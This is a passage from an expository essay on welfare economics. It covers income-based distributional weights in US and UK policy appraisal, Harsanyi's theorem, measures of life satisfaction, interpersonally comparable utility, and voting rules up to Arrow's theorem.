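Hammitt also describes a method that gives a much lower figure for e. It assumes that a small cut in the risk of death is equally good for everyone, so if Ana would pay a quarter as much for it as Ben, a dollar must matter four times as much to her. In studies of the value of a statistical life, WTP for safety rises only about 0.6% when income rises 1%, so e is about 0.6 by this method. If survival is worth more to people who have more to live on, e is lower still.

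I think the agreement around 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that marginal utility really falls at that rate, but better evidence that e is not zero, since even the lowest estimate gives poorer people a noticeably larger weight. If one person has an income of 20,000 and another has 200,000, the poorer person's dollar counts about four times as much when e is 0.6 and about 32 times as much when e is 1.5.

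Another way to choose e is to ask how much waste one would accept in moving money from a richer person to a poorer one. Suppose the richer person has twice the poorer person's income. The transfer raises weighted welfare as long as the share lost is below 50% if e is 1, 58% if e is 1.25, 65% if e is 1.5 and 75% if e is 2. Someone who would reject taking $100 from the richer person to give the poorer one $40 should not use an e above about 1.3.

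### The American reversal

Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should analyse regulations. In April 2023 OMB published a draft revision, its first since 2003, which recommended ways of using distributional weights. At least one peer reviewer urged OMB to drop the weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB kept them in the final version, issued on November 9, 2023.

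The revised circular allowed but did not require agencies to use weights. An agency could divide the people affected into groups and weight each group's net benefits by the formula above, using the group's median income, the national median as the reference, and an e of 1.4. On the same day, OMB put the same formula in Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. Liscow and Sunstein, in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, treat spending as a separate case from regulation. This distinction is reasonable because taxpayers in general pay for most federal programmes, and unweighted WTP is most misleading when the people who benefit do not bear the cost.

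The new guidance lasted little more than a year. President Trump revoked the order that had started the revision, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. On January 31, 2025, another executive order directed OMB to withdraw the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and bring back the September 17, 2003 version. Hammitt notes that the 2003 version does not endorse weighting. On April 8, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the October 1992 edition of Circular A-94.

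Supporters have kept working on distributional weighting. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents an approach meant for agencies to use instead of devising their own. It describes weighting as a way to overcome a bias against people with lower incomes, which is fair if the aim is to measure welfare and not just add up money.

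### Weights in the British Green Book

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to judging proposals for public spending, still includes weights. It sets e at 1.3 and compares the median income of the affected group with the national median. Analysts first adjust household incomes for size, since a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four.

Suppose the national median is £36,000 after this adjustment and a programme gives £1 million to a group whose median is £24,000. The group's weight is 1.5^1.3, or 1.69, so the programme counts as £1.69 million. The analyst must also show the unweighted figure. If a proposal's distributional effects are small, describing them in words may be enough.

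Until now British officials have used a different e for people in the future. They discount later benefits partly because future people will probably be richer, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses an e of 1 for this. A pound to someone twice as rich in the future therefore counts as 0.50 before any other discounting, compared with 0.41 for a pound to someone twice as rich today.

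HM Treasury's review recommended 1.25 for both inequality between people today and inequality between generations. It accepted that these are different matters, but defended the single figure as a "simplifying public convention". For the group in the example, the change would lower the weight only from 1.69 to 1.66. The Treasury published its response to the review in October 2026. According to University of York (2026), the government cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%.

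The Green Book includes a formula for the weights, but as late as 2023, specialists knew of no British government appraisal that had used them.

### Would cash or taxes do it better?

A very wasteful way of helping the poor can pass a weighted cost-benefit test. Suppose a project takes 100 from people on twice the reference income and delivers only 15 to people on half of it. With e = 1.4, the loss counts as 38 and the gain as 40, so the project passes. Paying the same 100 in cash would give the poorer group 67, even if a third were lost on the way.

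Weights can also rule out projects that could help everyone. Suppose a project gives 100 to the richer group and costs the poorer group 30. The weighted total is 38 − 79 = −41. But if the richer group also paid the poorer group 40, the richer group would gain 60 and the poorer group 10.

Both examples show that analysts should include cash payments among the options they compare. They do not show that weights are wrong, since the weighted total also ranks the cash payment above the wasteful project and ranks the project with compensation above no project. If nobody will pay the compensation, rejecting the second project may well be right.

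Economists have a more general argument for leaving distribution to the tax system. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made it for government programmes in 1979, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made it for legal rules in 1994. Suppose a rule costs everyone with Ben's income 100 and gives everyone with Ana's income 60, wasting 40. The rule narrows the gap between Ben and Ana by 160, so it discourages work just as much as a tax of 100 on him and a payment of 60 to her would. The tax and payment would leave both of them as well off as the rule would, but the government would have 40 left over. Since it could use that 40 to make both of them better off, they should both prefer the tax.

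The argument for leaving redistribution to the income tax is strong if two conditions hold. First, a rule's effects on people must depend only on their income. A rule about workplace safety or pollution affects people with the same income very differently, depending on where they work and live, and an income tax can't reproduce that. Second, the government must actually change the tax.

The second condition often fails. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that American areas more exposed to Chinese imports received more government transfers, but that these replaced only a small part of the income households lost. An agency deciding on a rule usually has no power over taxes and no reason to expect Congress to change them in response. If it ignores distribution because taxes could deal with it, it repeats Kaldor's step of recommending a policy because the losers could be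 compensated, whether or not they will be.

Defenders of Kaplow and Shavell can reply that voters care about the overall distribution of income and will adjust taxes over time. If so, voters would offset redistribution through regulations by reducing transfers elsewhere, and only the regulations' inefficiency would remain. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far taxes respond to the effects of other policies. Where they respond little, as seems to have happened with Chinese imports, I think the case for using weights is good.

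### One value of a statistical life

Income weights are hard to combine with the single value of a statistical life that American agencies apply to rich and poor. According to *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, that uniform value has no basis in theory, though it stops analysts from favouring poorer neighbourhoods as places for hazardous sites.

A uniform value already works like a weight on benefits, so an analyst who adds income weights may correct for income twice. In an earlier example, a small cut in the risk of death was worth 100 to Ben and 10 to Ana, and the uniform value was the average, 55. With e = 1 and a reference income of 110,000, Ben's weight is 0.55 and Ana's is 5.5. Multiplying each person's own figure by their weight gives the uniform value, 55, for both. Multiplying the uniform value by the weights gives 30 for Ben and 303 for Ana, which treats her safety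 as ten times as important as his.

Costs need weights too. If only benefits are weighted, Ana may still have to pay 50 for protection worth 10 to her, because that benefit counts as 10 × 5.5 = 55. With the same weight, her cost counts as 50 × 5.5 = 275, and the rule rightly fails the cost-benefit test.

Weighting people's own WTP makes everyone's safety count equally only if WTP for safety rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall. If WTP rises by 0.6% for each 1% of income and e is 1.4, protecting someone with a tenth of Ben's income counts about six times as much as protecting Ben. Few people would accept that as a general rule. An agency can avoid it by using one value for everyone's safety and weighting only the costs, but it then has to admit that it values lives equally on principle and not because of what people would pay.

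### Whose judgement?

Giving everyone a weight of 1 is an ethical choice, so the frequent objection that weights bring ethics into economics applies to equal weights too. Harberger valued equal weights as a common convention that analysts could not adjust to suit their own projects. A government can get much of the same protection against such adjustments by publishing one formula with one value of e, as Britain and the United States did.

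Hammitt concludes that officials have to choose weights by judgement, because evidence can inform the choice but cannot confirm it. Extreme incomes make this difficult. With e = 1.4, a dollar to someone on a sixteenth of the median income counts 49 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median. Many people with incomes that low are students or business owners in a bad year, whose income that year is a poor guide to how well they live. Analysts can reduce the effect of such cases by capping the weights, for example at 5, but they need to report and defend the cap too.

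Officials also have to decide whether the weights should depend on anything besides income. Hammitt thinks that, at a given income, an extra dollar probably does less for older people, because they have fewer years of spending to cover and poor health can limit what they enjoy. Health costs that insurance does not cover make an extra dollar more valuable to them. A formula that gave pensioners a lower weight would be hard to defend in public, even if its assumptions about utility were right.

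The need for consistency also limits the choice of weights. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 that governments could base weights on any characteristic they thought relevant. Itai Sher showed in 2024 that such weights can rank policies in a circle, as the compensation test did with Gorman's three policies. Weights avoid this only if they come from a single social welfare function that adds up a number for each person, so officials can't choose each group's weight separately.

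## Can utility be measured and compared in some other way?

The formula for income weights relies on an assumption about how utility depends on income. Economists could check this assumption if they had a measure of utility that wasn't based on money. They have looked for one in people's choices among gambles, in survey answers about how satisfied people are, and in transfers that are worth the same to everyone.

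### Numbers from gambles

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utility from a person's ranking of gambles. Ana, as before, prefers a holiday in the mountains to one at the lake, and either to staying at home. We give the mountains a value of 1 and home 0. We offer her a choice between the lake for certain and a gamble that sends her to the mountains with some probability and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the gamble if that probability is 99% and the lake if it is 1%. If she is indifferent at 60%, the lake has a value of 0.6.

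This fits the numbers 1, 4 and 6 that we first gave her holidays, because 4 is 60% of the way from 1 to 6. It does not fit the squared numbers, because 16 is only 43% of the way from 1 to 36. We can therefore use her ranking of gambles to distinguish between these scales, which we could not do with her ranking of the three holidays.

We can also use the numbers to predict choices she has not yet faced. Suppose a weekend in the city is as good to her as a 30% chance of the mountains, otherwise home. She can toss a coin for the lake or the city, or toss a coin for the mountains or home. If we replace the lake and the city with the gambles she ranks equal to them, the first coin toss gives her a 45% chance of the mountains (half of 60% plus half of 30%). The second gives her a 50% chance, so she should choose it. In general, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes,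 weighted by their probabilities.

This works only if replacing a prize with an equally good one never changes how she ranks the whole gamble, a condition called independence. She must also rank all gambles consistently, and there must always be some probability at which she is indifferent. If she meets these conditions, only the zero and the unit of her utility scale are arbitrary.

Many people violate independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described people who prefer 1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If we set the utility u of winning nothing at 0, their first choice implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and their second implies the opposite. For people who choose this way,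 the utility we measure for an outcome depends on which gambles we offer them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, used these numbers to argue for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person's ranking of gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society's ranking meets them too. He also assumed that if everyone ranks two gambles equally, so does society. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant:

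W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The last assumption implies that W depends only on people's utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two outcomes. Each person's utility is then the average of its values in the two outcomes. W is also the average of its two values, because society judges gambles by their averages too. So averaging everyone's utilities across two outcomes also averages W. Only linear functions have this property, just as only linear relabellings preserve a person's ranking of steps.

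The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose a policy raises Ana's utility by 0.3 and lowers Ben's by 0.2. With equal weights, social welfare rises by 0.1. If Ben's weight is twice Ana's, it falls by 0.1. Both social rankings meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. The weights also have no meaning until someone sets the size of Ben's unit of utility relative to Ana's, and choices among gambles can't do that, as in Robbins's caste example. Harsanyi thought that factual information about people could provide an objective basis for the weights, and that value judgements are needed where that information is lacking.

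Some critics reject the assumption that society should judge gambles by their averages. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights and an equal need for a single dose of medicine. Under Harsanyi's conditions, tossing a coin for it is as good as giving it to Ana. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out fairness, since the coin toss gives Ben a chance.

### Do the numbers measure well-being?

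Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later made precise and *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* reviews. Ana may dislike taking risks with her well-being, so it could be any increasing function of these numbers. If it is their square, the lake gives her only 36% of the extra well-being that the mountains would. The same difficulty limits estimates of e from gambles.

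Suppose Ben has the same preferences as Ana and the same weight. Society can send both of them to the lake, or send one to the mountains and leave the other at home. The utilities from gambles add up to 1.2 for the lake and 1 for the other plan, so by Harsanyi's theorem society should choose the lake. But if each person's well-being is the square of their utility, total well-being is 0.72 for the lake and 1 for the other plan, so Bentham's utilitarianism, which maximises total well-being, would choose the other plan.

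Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem that give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning, and they judge his argument incomplete but not flawed. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him more directly. She argues that "well-being" never had a precise enough quantitative meaning for anyone to ask whether it matches the numbers from gambles, and that if several quantities fit the word equally well, Harsanyi was entitled to pick one.

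I find this defence convincing if gambles are our only evidence about the size of a person's gains. But people also seem able to say how well their lives are going, and Pigou thought they could compare satisfactions directly. If so, we can ask whether their reports agree with their gambles.

### Weights from gambles alone

Some economists have tried to set the weights without any outside comparison of people. Peitler and Schlag's rule, for example, gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Arrow had called a rule of this kind "extremely unsatisfactory" because an option that nobody would choose can affect the result.

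Suppose Ana and Ben must choose among X, Y and M. A fourth option, D, would give Ana 0 and Ben −40, so it is no better than Y for either of them.

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum of rescaled utilities, without D | Sum of rescaled utilities, with D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| M | 6 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Without D, M is best. Adding D widens Ben's range from 10 to 50, which shrinks the differences between his other options and makes X best.

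Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) remove the problem in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, first proposed in 2024. They set 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best outcomes among the Pareto-efficient options, those where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. D then has no effect, and M remains best. They measure an option's inefficiency by how far its average rescaled utility falls below that of the best option, and prove that this is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets six conditions. For instance, it must not depend on people's names, and the inefficiency of a gamble must be the average inefficiency of its outcomes.

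The measure is useful where money is unavailable or inappropriate. For example, students might choose rooms one after another in a random order. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that, in the worst case, no other method that uses only students' rankings and gives them no reason to lie can reduce the inefficiency by more than 28%.

But like Peitler and Schlag's rule, it treats the distance between 0 and 1 as equally important for everyone. If Ana uses a wheelchair and needs a room on the ground floor, while Ben slightly prefers one view to another, both ranges count as 1.

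### Asking people how satisfied they are

Governments also ask people directly, usually with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask it.

Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* gives two conditions for comparing such answers. People must use the scale evenly, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big a gain as going from 7 to 8, and the same number must mean the same thing for different people. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argued that without the first condition, most comparisons of average happiness are worthless, even if everyone reports in the same way.

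Suppose half the people in one town rate their satisfaction 0 and half rate it 10, while everyone in another town rates it 4. If the ratings show only the order of people's satisfaction, we can relabel 4 as 6, since 6 is still between 0 and 10.

| | Average with the original numbers | Average with 4 relabelled as 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone at 4 | 4 | 6 |

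If one town has at least as large a share of people at or above each level of the scale, no relabelling can reverse the comparison. Neither town meets this condition here, because the first has more people at 10 and the second has more people above 0.

Short scales make comparison even harder. The General Social Survey in the United States asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and two people who give the same answer may feel quite different. We could be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gave the lowest answer, nobody in B gave the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer was at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings on subjects such as marriage, disability and unemployment, and none met these conditions.

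Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If we relabel each level h as e^h, the mean becomes e^(mean + variance/2), which puts B ahead, at 4.57 to A's 4.48. A relabelling of this kind, or its mirror image, can reverse any difference in means unless the two standard deviations are equal. The new scale isn't far-fetched, since it makes the distribution of happiness less lopsided than that of American incomes.

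Bond and Lang applied this to the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that richer people in a country are happier but the country does not become happier as it grows richer. If happiness follows a bell curve, its average in the United States fell slightly between 1973 and 2006 as incomes rose, but the differences between people also shrank. Average happiness rises with income if we moderately stretch the bottom of the scale, so that escaping misery counts for more. The rise becomes statistically significant only with a much more extreme stretch.

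How far people would have to depart from an even scale matters as much as whether they could. In the example of the two towns, the comparison reverses only if a 4 is worth more than a 5 would be on an even scale. For that to happen, the steps below 4 would have to be, on average, more than one and a half times as large as the steps above it. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close people's answers are to cardinal, instead of whether they are exactly cardinal.

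### Do the answers behave like a scale?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. People gave numerical ratings of their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald checked these ratings against whether people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the following year.

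In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the action better than a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education and marital status. Some margins were tiny, as with moving house in Germany, where the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation. The shape of the relationship matters more for the dispute with Bond and Lang. The probability of leaving fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, though some of the graphs were curved, most clearly for separations in Britain.

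A straight line does not prove that the steps are equal. The graphs combine two unknown relationships, between feelings and numbers and between feelings and actions, and a bend in one could cancel a bend in the other. But the bends would have to cancel in much the same way for homes, jobs and hospital visits in three countries, which seems unlikely to me. So the study is good evidence that people use these scales fairly evenly. It is weaker evidence about overall life satisfaction, since the questions concerned particular parts of life.

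Kaiser and Oswald's results are weaker evidence that Ana's 7 means the same as Ben's, because their main estimates compare each person with themselves in other years. That shows whether a 7 is better than a 5 for Ana. Their graphs look much the same when they compare different people, so people probably don't use the numbers in wildly different ways. But wherever their data allowed it, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and they rejected this every time.

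### How much should a gain matter at each level?

Even if life satisfaction is cardinal and comparable, we still have to decide whether a gain matters more for someone who is badly off. In August 2025, Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults to suppose that helping someone rise from 2 to 3 on the scale is worth 100, and to say how much each higher step is worth, from 0 to 100. These are the median answers.

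| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina fitted a formula in which the value of an extra point is proportional to 1/U^α, where U is the person's present satisfaction, and estimated α at 0.48. Using this formula is close to adding up the square roots of everyone's satisfaction. The survey answers are an estimate of what Acland and Greenberg call equity-weights, and they can change which policy comes out ahead. Moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9 adds more points than moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3, but with the survey's weights the first policy is worth 75,000 and the second 100,000.

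Layard and Oparina explicitly assume that life satisfaction is cardinal and comparable between people. They point out that when people answer twice, their answers differ by about the same amount at every point on the scale, which suggests that the steps are equal. But the survey told respondents to rely on their own understanding of each level. A respondent who thinks that going from 2 to 3 is a bigger improvement than going from 9 to 10 would value it more even if they didn't care about inequality, so the 0.48 may partly reflect uneven steps.

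The formula also needs a true zero, which cardinal utility does not have. If we renumber the scale to run from 1 to 11, the values of the first and last steps imply an α of about 0.59 instead of 0.47, even though nobody's valuations have changed. Renumbering does not change the values in the table, so the table is safer to use.

About 21% of respondents said that the questions made no sense to them at all. Their answers gave an α of about −0.1, compared with 0.61 for those who said the questions made complete sense. Layard and Oparina conclude that the estimate of 0.48 may be too low. But the scale stopped at 100, so respondents could not say that a higher step matters more than the first, which could make the estimate too high.

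In a study that Layard and Oparina discuss, Cooper and colleagues offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then moving from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12 based on the gambles, depending on how the answers are combined, and about 50 based on Layard and Oparina's survey. Perhaps people dislike risking a miserable life much more than they dislike inequality between lives. If so, the two methods measure different things, much as Sen and Weymark suspected.

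### A common unit

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure their utility against. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose one that does not depend on feelings or surveys. They count people's utilities as comparable if a single transfer, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start.

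Let Ana's utility be ½ ln(loaves) + ½ ln(cheese), which ranks baskets as before, and let Ben's be ¼ ln(loaves) + ¾ ln(cheese). Suppose the transfer multiplies everything in a person's basket by e^t, about a 1% increase when t is 0.01. Ana's utility rises by ½t + ½t = t, and Ben's by ¼t + ¾t = t. Both utilities are therefore measured in the same unit, roughly "1% more of everything".

Caradonna and Raines prove that every smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, and that choosing the unit fixes the function except for a constant. They also prove that a planner must add up comparable utilities if the planner uses only differences measured in the common unit, treats everyone alike and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions. Utilities are comparable if and only if, at every point, some small change would raise them all at the same rate.

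A set fails the test, and so has no common unit, if no change would please everyone. It also fails if two people have the same preferences but one person's utilities are ten times the other's, as Robbins's visitor claimed for his caste. The definition rules out the visitor's claim but does not show that it is false. Caradonna and Raines say they do not claim to measure how satisfied people actually are.

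A larger difficulty is that several transfers may qualify. If the transfer multiplies only the bread by e^t, Ana's utility rises by ½t and Ben's by ¼t, so we have to multiply Ana's utility by 2 and Ben's by 4 to make both rise by t. Suppose a policy gives Ana 3% more of everything and takes 2% of everything from Ben.

| Shared transfer | Ana's multiplier | Ben's multiplier | Total effect of the policy |
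| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% more of everything | 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| 1% more bread | 2 | 4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 1% more cheese | 2 | 1.33 | 6 − 2.7 = +3.3 |

The same thing happens with gambles, which explains why Harsanyi's weights are undetermined. If the transfer moves probability from one set of prizes to another, the comparable utilities are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the weights depend on which prizes we choose. If it multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor, the comparable utilities are the logarithms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, where each utility is first measured from that of the worst prize. Adding these logarithms ranks options by the product of people's utilities, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences are varied enough, these two types and mixtures of them are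 the only possibilities. This partly answers Sen and Weymark, because it excludes squared utilities, but it gives no reason to prefer the sum of utilities to their product.

Caradonna and Raines also show that a sum of comparable utilities can disagree with a sum of money-metric utilities, the incomes people would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as they are. In a rescaled version of their example, three households have incomes of 100, 100 and 200. They spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on bread and the rest on cheese, and both goods cost 1. A tax that raises the price of bread by 4.3% would bring in 10, as would a tax that raises the price of cheese by 5.9%. The table shows the households' combined loss from each tax, ignoring changes in what they buy.

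| How we measure the loss | Bread tax | Cheese tax | Less harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Common unit: 1% more of everything | 6.5 | 8.8 | Bread tax |
| Money-metric utility, with bread at 2 and cheese at 1 | 15.5 | 13.1 | Cheese tax |

The common unit counts losses as percentages of income, so a unit of money matters half as much to the richest household as to the others. The money metric instead gives the most weight to money lost by the richest household. At the metric's reference prices bread is expensive, and the richest household eats the most bread, so it would need the most income to live as it does now. Each unit of money it loses counts as 1.67, against 1.11 and 1.33 for the other two. No common unit can justify adding these money-metric figures.

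However, the case for the bread tax also depends on the unit. With these preferences, a transfer that raises the square root of each household's cheese by the same number also qualifies as a unit. In that unit, the loss is 0.75 from the bread tax and 0.66 from the cheese tax, so the planner should tax cheese after all. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units qualify, choosing one requires further economic or ethical reasons.

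## What can be concluded from people's rankings alone?

Choosing a common unit of utility takes a judgement that people's preferences do not settle. Some economists have tried to do without a common unit, drawing conclusions only from the order in which each person ranks the options. The least controversial of these conclusions is that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it.

### Unanimous preferences

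A state is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible from it, and we can check this knowing only how each person ranks the alternatives. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have 12 units of food and each cares only about their own share. Throwing 2 units away is inefficient, because handing them out would help someone and hurt nobody. But every division that uses all 12 units is efficient, even the one that gives Ben everything, because the others can gain only if he loses. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) says the criterion takes "no interest whatever in distributional issues".

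Ranking one option above another only when everybody prefers it never produces a contradiction, but it leaves most pairs of options unranked. In practice this favours the status quo. Under such a rule, landlords could have blocked the repeal of the Corn Laws. If Britain had started with free trade, bread buyers could have blocked the tariffs. The rule ranks neither policy above the other, so whichever came first would stay in place.

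Unanimity can also mislead when people are mistaken about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. If each thinks he has an 80% chance, at least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

### Rothbard and the free market

Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) combined the unanimity rule with the view that economists can know what someone prefers only from a choice the person actually makes. On this view, a survey of WTP provides no evidence of people's preferences, because respondents may be joking or lying.

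In the last part of the essay, on *Welfare Economics*, Rothbard applied this to markets and governments. If Ana sells Ben a bicycle, both have shown that they expect to gain. Carl may envy them, but he has not shown it by any choice, so economists should ignore his envy. Rothbard concluded that free exchange always raises social utility. If the government forbids the sale, Ana and Ben lose while the officials presumably gain, and economists can't weigh the gain against the losses. Since all government spending depends on compulsory taxes, he also concluded that "no act of government whatever can increase social utility".

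This goes further than his premises allow. If economists can't compare the officials' gain with Ana and Ben's loss, they don't know whether social utility rose or fell. Caplan (1999), in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, points out that Rothbard therefore can't call any government action inefficient either. Carl's silence also doesn't prove whether he minds the sale or is indifferent to it, so economists who follow Rothbard's standard should be agnostic about whether voluntary exchange raises social utility too.

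Caplan also rejects the view that only actions are evidence of preferences, because people know by introspection that they have preferences they never act on, such as wanting an ice cream when no shop is near. Rothbard accepted introspection elsewhere, when he criticised psychologists who studied only outward behaviour.

The disagreement matters most for goods that people enjoy together. Suppose a flood wall costs 12 and is worth 6 to each of Ana, Ben and Carl. None of them would build it alone, and if each hopes that the others will pay, nobody builds it. A tax of 4 each would leave all three better off by their own rankings. Rothbard would say that their failure to build the wall shows that they didn't want it enough, and that people who preferred paying to going without would pay. Caplan answers that the cost of reaching an agreement is usually enough to explain why they don't. Rothbard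 had a better point when he asked how anyone could know that nobody objects to being forced to pay. We might find out if there are only three neighbours, but we can safely assume that at least one person in three million objects.

Fegley and Israel (2024), in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, defend Rothbard against a counterexample about blackmail. A man who pays a blackmailer $1 million to keep his secrets quiet prefers paying to exposure, but he would have been better off if the blackmailer had left him alone. They reply that a choice shows only that someone gained compared with the option they gave up at that moment, not that their utility is higher than it was before.

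This makes Rothbard's position more consistent, but much weaker. A man who hands his wallet to a robber also prefers this to being shot. Fegley and Israel can distinguish the two cases because they think gossip violates nobody's rights and robbery does. The verdict then depends on a theory of rights, although Rothbard said he reached his conclusions without any ethical judgement.

### Majority voting

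If people disagree, we can let the majority decide. Suppose a town can afford only one of a park, a library and a pool, and its three voters rank them as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Carl | Pool | Park | Library |

Ana and Carl prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Carl prefer the pool to the park. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

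Majority voting works better when people disagree along a single dimension. Suppose the options are tax rates, and each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority preferences then never form a circle, and the middle voter's favourite rate beats every other. But welfare economics is largely about who gets what, and Sen notes that majority voting is especially inconsistent there. For any division of 12 units of food among Ana, Ben and Carl, two of them can do better by voting to take some from the third.

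Votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose five households vote on whether to hold a street market on Sundays. Three would slightly prefer the market, and two would be miserable with it. The market wins by three votes to two, and it would win by the same margin if the three cared deeply and the two hardly at all. WTP does reflect the difference: if the three would pay 10 each for the market and the two would pay 50 each for quiet, the totals are 30 and 100, though the two may be willing to pay more only because they are richer.

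Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proved in 2010 that a vote between two options maximizes total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, meaning the difference in utility between the options for that person. To set the weights, we would have to compare different people's stakes, which we can't do from their votes alone.

### The Borda count

Rankings of three or more options contain information that a vote on two of them leaves out. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. Suppose the five households also consider turning the street into a car park.

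| | Market | Quiet | Car park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three households rank market, quiet, car park | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |
| Two households rank quiet, car park, market | 1 each | 3 each | 2 each |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 7 |

Quiet wins and the car park comes last. If the council now drops the car park, a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. The market then gets 8 points and quiet gets 7, so the market wins, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

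The car park makes a difference because two households rank it between quiet and the market. The Borda count treats this as a sign that they care more about the choice than the other three, who rank nothing between the two. That is true in this case, but the inference depends on which options the council lists. Households can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If two of the three that want the market pretend to prefer the car park to quiet, quiet falls to 10 points and the market wins with 11. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

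### Arrow's theorem

Instead of studying one voting method at a time, Kenneth Arrow asked in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) which methods could meet a few basic conditions. In the standard modern version there are five:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
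- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society always follows, whatever anyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting fails the second, and the Borda count fails the fourth.

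The example of the park, the library and the pool shows why the conditions conflict. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. By the third condition, all the voters together are decisive. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive without Carl. Both prefer the library to the pool, so society does too. Now compare the park with the pool. If society prefers the park, Ana has prevailed over the other two. If it doesn't, society ranks the library above the pool and the pool at least as high as the park, so it must rank the library above the park. Only Ben has that preference, so he has prevailed over the other two.

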